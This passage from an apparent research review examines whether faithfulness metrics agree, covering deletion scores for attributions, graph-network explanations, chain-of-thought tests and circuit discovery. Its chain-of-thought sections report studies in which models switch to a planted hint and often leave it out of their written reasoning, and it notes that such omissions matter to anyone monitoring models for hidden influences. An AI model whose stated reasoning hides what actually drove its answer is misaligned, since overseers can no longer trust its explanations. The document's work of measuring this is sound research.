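| Correlation between importance and the effect of deletion | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the verdict | 8.1 | 10.5 |

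The poor result in the last row mostly reflects ties. Deleting one word rarely changes the model's prediction, so both explanations usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute.

These results assume that the random explanation is the less faithful one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds for each pair with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, their estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. They argue that $\varepsilon$ is small but don't measure it. If it were 0.2, the true figure for comprehensiveness, estimated at 77 per cent, could be anywhere from 57 to 97 per cent. The proof guarantees that comprehensiveness beats sufficiency on BERT only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.015.

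I'd-be-surprised cases aside, random numbers are also an easy opponent.

 

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between attribution methods, none of which assigns importance at random. A score could distinguish every method from noise and still fail to distinguish a good method from a bad one. For example, an edge map isn't random, but it doesn't depend on the classifier.

The test may also favour scores that work the same way as the attributions. Two of the four attribution methods Chan and colleagues used, LIME and word omission, remove words and record the effect on the output. Comprehensiveness does the same, so some of its success could come from the shared method, an effect Campbell and Fiske called method variance.

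In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) repeated the test with five attribution methods that don't delete words, and the results were much worse. Average diagnosticity was 39 per cent for a normalised version of comprehensiveness and 35 per cent for sufficiency. Both papers tested BERT on the same film-review dataset, where comprehensiveness scored 75 per cent in Chan and colleagues' paper and 41 per cent in Zhao and Aletras's.

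Ties may explain part of the gap, since the normalised formulas set any rise in confidence to zero. The papers' different attribution methods may also explain some of it, but probably not all, because comprehensiveness still scored only 43 per cent with integrated gradients, the only method in both papers.

Zhao and Aletras also found cases where a random selection has a real advantage. In a medical abstract about the blood-pressure drug aliskiren, one attribution method mostly selected repeats of "aliskiren", "from" and "in", while the random selection covered a wider range of words. A long random selection can also contain enough information to support the answer by itself. So a random selection isn't necessarily unfaithful, at least for scores based on deletion. Researchers have since adapted diagnosticity to written reasoning, under the name *causal diagnosticity*.

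### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained on whole sentences may behave oddly on *off-distribution* inputs, such as sentences with half the words missing. If its confidence falls after a deletion, the score doesn't show whether the model lost information it relied on or only reacted to a strange input. Subtracting the effect of random deletion, as Tomsett and colleagues did for their deletion curves, corrects for the average strangeness of the inputs but not for some deletions producing stranger inputs than others.

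The replacement value can distort the score in another way. *GInX-Eval* (2023) repeats a criticism that deletion tests favour parts of the input that are far from the replacement value. If deleting a pixel means turning it black, deleting a pixel that is already black changes nothing, however much the model relied on it.

One remedy, known as ROAR, removes the most relevant pixels from the training images, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures how far its accuracy falls. The altered images are familiar to the new classifier, but it isn't the classifier the maps were meant to explain. The test also can't score an individual map.

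Zhao and Aletras tried deleting tokens partially. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and their method sets a random share of those numbers to zero in proportion to the token's importance. For comprehensiveness, a token with importance 0.8 loses about 80 per cent of its numbers. Diagnosticity rose, but only to 53 per cent for comprehensiveness and 46 per cent for sufficiency. The method also has an obvious flaw, because an attribution that gives every token an importance near 1 erases almost the whole input and so tends to get a high comprehensiveness score unless someone first rescales the importance scores.

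### Explanations known to be wrong

Some of the most useful recent evidence comes from *graph neural networks*, which classify graphs, such as molecules, made of points (*nodes*) joined by links (*edges*). An explanation is usually a small part of the graph. Researchers score the explanation by altering that part, to test whether it is necessary, or by altering everything else, to test whether it is sufficient.

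Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for these scores too. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that a score may be poor because the network handles altered graphs badly rather than because the explanation is poor.

The choice of alteration also matters. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) scored the explanations of three networks for sufficiency in two ways. One method only deleted edges outside the explanation, while the other could also swap in material from another graph. The top two networks scored 81 and 78 under one method and 82 and 84 under the other, which reversed their order. These gaps could be noise, since the scores had spreads of one to three points. The paper also proves that the choice of alteration can change a score by as much as its whole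 range. This is stronger evidence that the scores aren't interchangeable, though it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

Azzolin and colleagues also found that some necessity scores don't penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges. Suppose a network's prediction for a node depends only on that node's immediate neighbour, and the graph is a long chain. One explanation contains only the edge to the neighbour, and another contains the entire chain. Deleting either explanation cuts the node off from its neighbour, so both get the same score. Azzolin and colleagues' score instead deletes a fixed number of edges from the explanation, so the more irrelevant edges it contains, the less likely the deletion is to remove one that matters. When they enlarged one network's explanations from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, their new score fell from 54 to 34, while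 an existing score rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

A year later, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) used explanations that are wrong by construction instead of assuming that random explanations are unfaithful. Its networks combine an extractor, which selects a piece of the graph as the explanation, with a classifier that receives only that piece.

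In the simplest example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then pass the classifier only the violet node if there are more blue nodes and only the green node otherwise. The classifier can then get the answer from the colour of the node it receives. The network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation is always one of the two irrelevant nodes.

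A sufficiency test can miss this. When a graph has more red nodes than blue, the explanation is the green node. Deleting everything else leaves no red or blue nodes, so blue isn't ahead and the extractor selects the green node again. The prediction stays the same, so the explanation appears perfectly sufficient.

Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of network to give such explanations on four datasets, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy, and checked how well existing scores rejected them. The table gives the lowest and highest rejection rates across the three networks, in per cent:

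| What the score alters | Coloured nodes | Handwritten digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes everything outside the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Deletes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Swaps everything outside it for part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Combines all kinds of change outside it (their own score) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

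The swapping score is nearly perfect on two datasets and nearly useless on the other two, so success on one benchmark is weak evidence that a score will work on another. The paper's own score is the most dependable of these, but it still misses about half of the bad explanations on the coloured nodes. Unlike most networks, the ones tested have a separate extractor that can covertly pass along the answer, so these rates may not apply to ordinary attributions. The test is still harder and more informative than checking whether a score beats random numbers.

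### Agreement among deletion scores

A recent comparison on language models found more agreement. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 attribution methods to four models, including BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, that process documents such as forms and receipts. It used eight datasets, ranked the methods by each faithfulness score and correlated the rankings. Five scores, including sufficiency, a deletion curve and faithfulness correlation, correlated strongly with one another. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others.

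Both outliers had practical defects. Infidelity gave nearly identical results for every method except the two based on attention. Monotonicity was a pass-or-fail test that explanations failed most of the time, because one small fluctuation in the model's confidence was enough to fail them. Chan and colleagues' "monotonicity", which did well in their comparison, is a correlation, so combining the two findings because the metrics share a name would be a jingle error.

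Saifullah and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict those of Tomsett and colleagues. They averaged each score over a dataset before ranking the methods, which smooths out much of the noise, while Tomsett and colleagues correlated scores for individual images. Two scores can therefore rank methods the same way on average but still differ on a particular explanation.

The agreement may also come partly from a shared procedure. The strongly correlated scores all replace parts of the input and use the same replacement values as the attribution methods. Occlusion, the attribution method that ranked best for faithfulness, also replaces parts of the input and measures how the output changes. Infidelity, which adds random noise instead, didn't correlate with these scores. But raw attention, which involves no replacement, also ranked near the top, so the shared procedure probably isn't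 the whole explanation. Saifullah and colleagues correlated faithfulness scores with each other and complexity scores with each other, but didn't report correlations between the two groups. Their results are therefore evidence of convergent validity, but they didn't check discriminant validity in the same way.

To limit the effect of unfamiliar inputs, they tried several replacement values and kept those that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the input being unfamiliar. But a replacement would also reduce accuracy less if it left some information behind, as the average colour left information about edges in Tomsett and colleagues' photographs.

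There is decent evidence that several deletion scores give similar average rankings of attribution methods on document classifiers, but much weaker evidence that any of them can be used to judge a single explanation. None of these comparisons tested a model that generates text. Better measurement may not remove every conflict between scores. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish errors in measuring an agreed quantity from disagreements about which quantity to measure, and they attribute most of the differences between faithfulness scores to such disagreements. They leave open whether the choice of replacement value is a problem of measurement or of what to measure.

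## Do faithfulness scores for written reasoning agree?

Most scores for input attributions at least share a procedure, which is to change the input and watch the output. Tests of written reasoning have less in common. Suppose someone adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question, and a model that would otherwise have answered C writes a paragraph about chemistry and answers B. Researchers could check three different things about that paragraph and report any of them as faithfulness:

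- *Mention*: whether the paragraph names the professor's hint as an influence.
- *Dependence*: whether the answer changes when someone deletes or alters the paragraph.
- *Shared processing*: whether the same internal computations drive both the reasoning and the answer.

The model's written reasoning could leave out the professor and still cause the model to answer B. It could also mention the professor but have no effect on the answer, because the model would have chosen B without writing anything. The three kinds of score could still agree in practice if models that do well on one usually do well on the others, so researchers have to check whether this happens.

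### Three judges of the same reasoning

Results can diverge a lot even when everyone is looking for mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested 12 models with between 7 billion and 1 trillion parameters on 498 questions, using five kinds of hint that point to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Three automatic classifiers then judged whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint:

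- A set of 38 text patterns, which look for phrases such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of cases.
- A pipeline that starts with those patterns and sends the unmatched cases to a panel of three language models found one in 82.6 per cent.
- Claude Sonnet 4, whose task was to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7 per cent.

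The pipeline and Sonnet gave the same verdict in 73.1 per cent of cases. That sounds respectable, but two judges who both answer "faithful" most of the time will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each judge kept its overall rate of "faithful" verdicts but assigned them independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

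For the professor's hint, which Young classes as "sycophancy", the two judges agreed in 56.5 per cent of cases. The pipeline accepted 97.3 per cent and Sonnet 53.9 per cent, so they would agree by chance in about 53.7 per cent. Kappa is therefore $(0.565 - 0.537)/(1 - 0.537)$, or 0.06.

| Type of hint | Pipeline: faithful (%) | Sonnet: faithful (%) | Cases only the pipeline accepted | Cases only Sonnet accepted | Kappa |
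|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a professor's opinion) | 97.3 | 53.9 | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency (an earlier answer) | 68.6 | 35.5 | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Unethical (improperly obtained information) | 88.4 | 79.4 | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Metadata (data attached to the question) | 60.4 | 69.9 | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader (grading material) | 80.6 | 77.7 | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

If the two judges had applied the same standard and made occasional errors, their disagreements should have split about evenly. Instead they split 883 to 2. Sonnet accepted almost nothing that the pipeline rejected, so the pipeline applied a looser standard on these hints. This difference also explains the very low kappa. Given how often each judge answered "faithful", the highest kappa they could have reached was only about 0.06. The verdicts were still related. If they had been unrelated, Sonnet would have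 accepted about 30 of the cases that the pipeline rejected, instead of 2.

In one of Young's examples, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The pipeline's text patterns count this as an acknowledgement. Sonnet doesn't, because the model presents the professor's opinion as incidental and its own analysis as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible. But the dataset contains only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, so its claim to have reached B independently is suspect. Sonnet's verdict is probably the better one here for someone who wants to know what changed the model's answer, while the pipeline's is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether a reader could spot the hint.

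On metadata hints, however, Sonnet accepted more cases than the pipeline, apparently because it treated vague phrases such as "the expected format" as references to the hint.

The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline, at 98.9 per cent, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. For DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline gave 94.8 per cent and Sonnet 74.8 per cent, while other researchers had earlier reported 39 per cent. They used a different prompt and model version, so the classifier doesn't account for the whole gap.

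Young had no human labels to compare with the verdicts, and all three classifiers used only the text. The results support Young's description of faithfulness as a family of related constructs, but they all concern one group of these constructs.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A language model's computation is spread over many components at once, and written reasoning compresses it into a single line of argument, so it always leaves something out. They call this *incompleteness* and distinguish it from unfaithfulness, where the text doesn't match what the model did.

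The study tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80 per cent of the time in every setting. The study then applied two tests of dependence to these failures.

*Filler Tokens* replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the failures passed this test, and in one setting 60 per cent did.

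*FUR* ("faithfulness through unlearning reasoning steps") retrains the model to forget one step of its reasoning, then has it answer without writing any reasoning. The original reasoning passes if at least one of its steps changes the answer when forgotten. For Llama-3.2-3B, FUR passed at least half of the failures it could score, whatever the task or hint.

So much of the reasoning that fails tests of mention passes tests of dependence. But the two dependence tests don't agree well either. Gemma-3-4B did better on Filler Tokens than on FUR, while the Llama models mostly showed the opposite pattern. Some of this conflict comes from the tests' design. FUR can only score cases where the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. Those are mostly the cases that fail Filler Tokens, because the answer stays the same without the reasoning, so few explanations could pass both tests.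 FUR is also lenient towards long explanations, since one influential step is enough to pass.

To test whether omissions are mere compression, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question. They reasoned that if the model is only being selective, more attempts should eventually produce a response that mentions the hint. Their measure, *faithful@k*, is the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ hint-following responses does so:

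$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses to a question that follow the hint, $c$ is how many of those mention the hint, and the average is over questions. With the professor's hint and 16 attempts, Gemma reached nearly 0.9, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference with metadata hints or with black squares marking the suggested answer.

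The figure for Gemma shows that the model can mention the hint, but a person who reads a single response might still usually find no mention of it. If every response had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 89 per cent of the time. A model that concealed the hint in most responses and mentioned it in the others would produce the same curve.

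Their causal evidence is more persuasive. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning that never names the hint can still carry part of its effect, because the hint changes the reasoning, which then changes the answer. In the professor example, the model might select chemical facts that favour B. Its paragraph would then be a cause of the answer but omit why the model argued for B. Barez and colleagues, who require faithful reasoning to disclose every critical cause, would still call that unfaithful. Someone monitoring a model for hidden influences would probably care more about that omission than about whether the paragraph affected the answer.

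### Needing the reasoning and following it

Dependence can mean that a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer, or that it follows whatever reasoning it is given. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested both in Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. The model scored 0.042 out of 1 on Filler Tokens, so its answers almost never changed when its reasoning was removed. The *controlled indirect effect* instead replaces the reasoning with a counterfactual version and checks whether the answer changes. The model scored 0.962 on this measure, so it nearly always followed the new reasoning.

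On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require several steps, the same model scored 0.708 on Filler Tokens and 0.612 on the controlled indirect effect, so the order of the two scores reversed. Wang and colleagues combine these scores with two others in a geometric mean, which is 0.165 for the ARC-Easy questions. The mean doesn't show how much the individual scores differ.

Scores agree much better when they come from the same edit. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the same questions in eight languages. They edited the models' reasoning in four ways and summarised the effect of each edit with three numbers. If an edit lowers the model's probability for its original answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop in probability is 0.3 and the drop in log-probability is about 0.41. The third number, which records whether the preferred answer changed,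 is 0 because the model still prefers its original answer.

Across individual responses, every pair of these numbers had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.67. The two kinds of drop ranked responses almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. The drops had a lower rank correlation with changes in the answer, which fell to 0.48 when the edit replaced a word with its opposite, because most drops in probability don't change the answer.

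All three numbers summarise the same before-and-after comparison, so their agreement is weak evidence that different methods capture the same property. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, this agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. The choice of number still sometimes affected the findings. Resck and colleagues' main result is that models rely more on their reasoning when answering factual questions in languages with less training text. With Filler Tokens, that trend was statistically significant only for the log-probability.

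The trend also depended on the edit. On factual questions, it appeared in the log-probabilities for three of the four edits but not for *Early Answering*, which keeps only the first third of the reasoning. On mathematics and logic questions, Early Answering gave a significant trend in the opposite direction.

Two studies use a test called *paraphrasing* but score it in opposite directions. In the original version, rewording the reasoning wasn't supposed to change the answer, so a changed answer counted against faithfulness. But Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases altered the reasoning substantially and changed the answer in 16 per cent of cases, twice as often as the one-word mistakes did. They therefore counted a changed answer in favour of faithfulness, as evidence that the model relied on its reasoning.

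### Looking inside the model

Parcalabescu and Frank compared several tests on 11 models and five tasks and also found that the results differed widely. They expected this because the tests set up different situations. They also point to a test by other researchers that turns an explanation into a new input and checks whether the model gives the same answer. Up to 14 per cent of explanations were rated unfaithful on one dataset and up to 40 per cent on another. A test of whether explanations mention inserted words showed no comparably large difference between the same datasets.

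More fundamentally, Parcalabescu and Frank object that these output-based tests measure only self-consistency, since a model's answer and explanation can match even if separate internal processes produced them. Conversely, a model could use shared parameters for both and still contradict itself. If they are right, even perfect agreement among the tests would show only that the tests measure self-consistency well.

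A different group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tried to test shared processing directly. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. They ran the model on each question with and without its written reasoning, and recorded which directions were active at the answer in both runs. Then they subtracted the shared directions from the run without reasoning and measured how much less probable the answer became:

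$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $r$ is the original activation and $r'$ is the activation after the subtraction. A larger drop counts as greater faithfulness.

Overlap was a poor predictor of how much the shared directions mattered. Of the questions that scored above the median on overlap, 54 per cent also scored above the median on $\Delta p$, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

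Wang and colleagues also compared $\Delta p$ with existing measures, using Llama-3.1-8B on a set of logic questions called LogiQA. The rank correlation was about 0.10 with tests that alter the written reasoning, 0.25 with FUR, and 0.30 with a score for the mismatch between a model's internal circuits and its written reasoning. They left out hint tests, which give only a yes-or-no result.

The 0.30 may indicate disagreement. A higher mismatch score means less faithful reasoning, so the two measures tend to conflict unless Wang and colleagues reversed the sign beforehand, which they don't mention. The mismatch score is also abbreviated CIE, which in *CASE* stands for the controlled indirect effect, so comparing "CIE" results across the two papers would be a jingle error.

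Wang and colleagues take the low correlations as confirmation that $\Delta p$ captures something the other measures miss. They may be right, but noisy measures would also produce low correlations, and the comparison includes no estimate of how reliable each measure is. The correlations also come from Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, the setting where $\Delta p$ is hardest to interpret. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues removed directions that were shared on more than 90 per cent of questions, since these might reflect the multiple-choice format and not the reasoning. On average, 87 per cent of $\Delta p$ remained, but for Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA only 30 per cent did, the lowest figure among the 15 combinations of model and dataset they checked.

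*Faithfulness as Information Flow* raises the further problem of what to do when a score contradicts the standard used to judge it. The paper calls reasoning necessary if changing it changes the answer, and it includes two scores for this. *KL-Nec* measures how much the model's answer probabilities shift when the answer's access to the reasoning is blocked. *Grad-Nec* measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, then calculates the reasoning's share of the total.

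The paper checks these scores on two models, using only questions where a hint changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3 per cent. If acknowledging the hint indicates faithfulness, Qwen should have the higher necessity scores. Qwen scored higher on Grad-Nec, and a separate entropy-based score for sufficiency also favoured it. But DeepSeek scored higher on KL-Nec, and that difference was statistically significant.

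The paper concludes that KL-Nec is biased and treats the gradient scores as its primary measures. But it judges the scores by whether models mention the hint, while KL-Nec measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Blocking the reasoning leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that openly follows the hint could still get the hinted answer from there. That might give Qwen a low KL-Nec score even if the measure is sound. Two models are also too few to validate a score, since a meaningless one would rank them correctly half the time. Grad-Nec could also be biased, because it sums over tokens and longer reasoning will tend to get a larger share.

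### Explanations with a known answer

Disagreement between scores doesn't show which one is wrong. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested scores by editing a model's knowledge so that they could tell in advance which of two explanations should be faithful. Their measure, *causal diagnosticity*, is the share of such pairs in which a score rates the faithful explanation higher. Chan and colleagues originally defined a measure of this kind for attributions.

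If one copy of a model is edited to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer, both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" should therefore be faithful to the researcher copy and unfaithful to the lawyer copy. Comparing the copies avoids the random explanations that Chan and colleagues rely on, which would make little sense here because random text isn't an explanation.

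Zaman and Srivastava applied the method to two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. They made most of the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt. The table gives each score's lowest and highest result over the eight combinations of model and task. Choosing at random would give 0.50.

| Score | Lowest | Highest |
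|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Early Answering | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| CC-SHAP, for reasoning before the answer | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, for explanations after the answer | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Simulatability (whether the explanation helps predict the answer) | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Counterfactual edits (whether the explanation mentions an inserted word) | 0.000 | 0.000 |

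No score beat chance by a statistically significant margin in all eight combinations. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, but it did so in five, and its best result was only 0.609. It counted a changed answer against the reasoning, the opposite of Resck and colleagues' rule. No score did significantly better than chance on the questions that need several steps.

Filler Tokens scored 0.824 on fact checking with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma, where it usually rated the wrong explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that such differences may arise because cutting or replacing the reasoning gives the model unfamiliar text, a problem that also affects deletion scores for attributions.

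The near-zero results at the bottom of the table mostly reflect ties, which count as failures here too. Ties are common because those scores are coarse, such as pass or fail. For fact-checking with Qwen, the pass-or-fail version of Filler Tokens scored 0.008, while the version that measures changes in probability scored 0.824. The near-zero results therefore don't show that a test for mention scores unfaithful explanations higher than faithful ones.

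The highest scores, 0.939 and 0.898 for CC-SHAP, should also be treated with caution. Both come from Gemma on the analogy task, where the edits worked badly. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model predicted the text of the supposedly faithful explanation better than that of the unfaithful one. On analogies it did so less than half the time, so the labels in that task may often be wrong. Without the analogy task, CC-SHAP's scores for reasoning before the answer range from 0.490 to 0.598.

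Even when an edit succeeds, the labels may be wrong. The main results use explanations that the researchers constructed to match the edits, because the models' own explanations often omitted the edited facts. An explanation can match the edit without being the reason for the model's answer. The edited model might reject "Rihanna is a singer" because of the new fact in its prompt or because of an unrelated effect of the edit, and the constructed explanation would be the same in both cases.

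## What counts as a circuit, and do different methods find the same one?

A circuit usually consists of the model's own parts, unlike the model's written reasoning, which is text and can misdescribe the model. But researchers still have to decide which parts to consider and what those parts must do to count as a circuit. Their choices differ enough that two papers on "the circuit" for one task can describe quite different objects.

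Many researchers have worked on the same task, *indirect object identification*. A model reads an unfinished sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the park, John handed the ball to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Researchers also run the model on a corrupted prompt, in which a third name such as "Sally" replaces the second "John", making "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

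In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. On their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output.

### Four choices behind one word

The current use of "circuit" goes back to Chris Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In* (2020), which defines a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, made of features and the weights that connect them. A subgraph is a subset of a network's parts (*nodes*) and the connections between them (*edges*). In an image classifier, for example, a circuit might connect detectors for wheels and windows to a detector for cars.

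For language models, researchers often build circuits from larger parts. The nodes in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* are attention heads and *MLPs*, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention. Even at this coarse scale, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between nodes.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that heads and neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. They instead build circuits from the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Because these autoencoders never reproduce a model's activations exactly, they include the errors as extra nodes. About 100 nodes accounted for most of a small model's performance on matching verbs to subjects, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison favors the learned features, since one error node can combine many uninterpreted values.

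In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) change the model instead, training small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is non-zero. The circuits' nodes are single neurons or channels, and their edges are single non-zero weights. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

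Circuits also differ in scope. Each attribution graph in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes one prompt, while Wang's circuit covers a whole family of prompts. The difference matters even within the indirect-object task, where Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual prompts fell into groups by template (as cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

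A circuit in the sense of *Zoom In* could in principle apply to every input, because the weights are the same for all of them. Gao and colleagues hope to find such circuits without any task data. The four main components of their string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. However, some of the circuit's nodes had other roles elsewhere in the training data.

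Researchers also disagree about what evidence is needed to call a subgraph a circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* requires the smallest subgraph that preserves the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, drop the size requirement because finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable, so an entire model treated as a single component counts as a circuit of itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require only a path from an input to an output, and measure separately how well the circuit matches the model. Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers "a substantial fraction" of the model's performance, and intentionally let the definition depend on the method.

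The remaining choice is whether a circuit includes an account of what its parts do. Suppose a network recognises rectangles by detecting edges, then right angles, and then checking for four right angles. Méloux and colleagues would use "circuit" only for the location of this computation, and treat the description of the steps as a separate part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues also found the circuits first, and then worked out what the parts did, which took about a day of a researcher's time for each of three circuits.

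| Case | Parts | Scope | Main evidence | Human-readable account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | Features and weights | Potentially all inputs | Weights | Largely built into the features |
| Wang's indirect-object circuit | Attention heads | One task | Interventions and reproduced behaviour | Roles for groups of heads |
| Marks and colleagues | Learned features and error terms | One dataset | Estimated effects of interventions, then reproduced behaviour | Labels for features but not for errors |
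| *Circuit Tracing* | Learned features in a replacement model | One prompt | Effects traced through the replacement | Labels for features |
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons, channels and single weights | One task | Reproduced behaviour, and its loss when the circuit is ablated | Added by hand for three circuits |

Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions, because those abstractions hide computations that nobody fully understands. But their own approach requires models that are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

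These choices can greatly change a circuit's size. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in the indirect-object task. They ran GPT-2 small on two prompts with different answers and copied the heads' outputs at the last word from one run to the other. A set of heads passed if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Three heads were enough, compared with 26 in Wang's circuit. The two results are compatible, because copying outputs only at the last word leaves out heads that act earlier in the sentence.

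### 85 perfect circuits in a tiny network

Even if researchers agree on all four choices, more than one circuit may meet their standard. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

One study trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

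The count of 85 perfect circuits overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Interpreting the circuits is the harder problem. Méloux and colleagues tried to assign each neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. They found an average of 536 consistent assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

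They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate results. To test whether a group of neurons carries an intermediate result, one can change that result in the algorithm, make the matching change to the neurons, and see whether the outputs still agree. Across the two algorithms, 159 ways of matching intermediate results to neurons passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

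The problem grew with the size of the network. When hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that began with a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one such explanation. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding operations beyond about four did not reduce it further.

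Méloux and colleagues could not search larger networks completely. In one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could therefore continue in at least that many ways. This network is still much simpler than a language model, and the counts don't show how many circuits a realistic task would have.

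### Comparing circuits by their edges

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, so they run a discovery method several times, or run several methods, and compare the results. The usual measure is the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number of different edges in the two combined:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have ten edges each and share five, the combined set has 15 edges and the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The index also falls when the circuits differ in size. If a 28-edge circuit contains all of a 10-edge circuit, the index is 10/28, or 0.36.

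Overlap is a poor substitute for faithfulness. If a model needs a chain of ten edges to produce an answer, a circuit with only nine of them has an overlap index of 0.9 with the full chain but can't produce the answer. If a model has two separate routes to the answer, the circuits for those routes have an overlap index of 0 even though both work.

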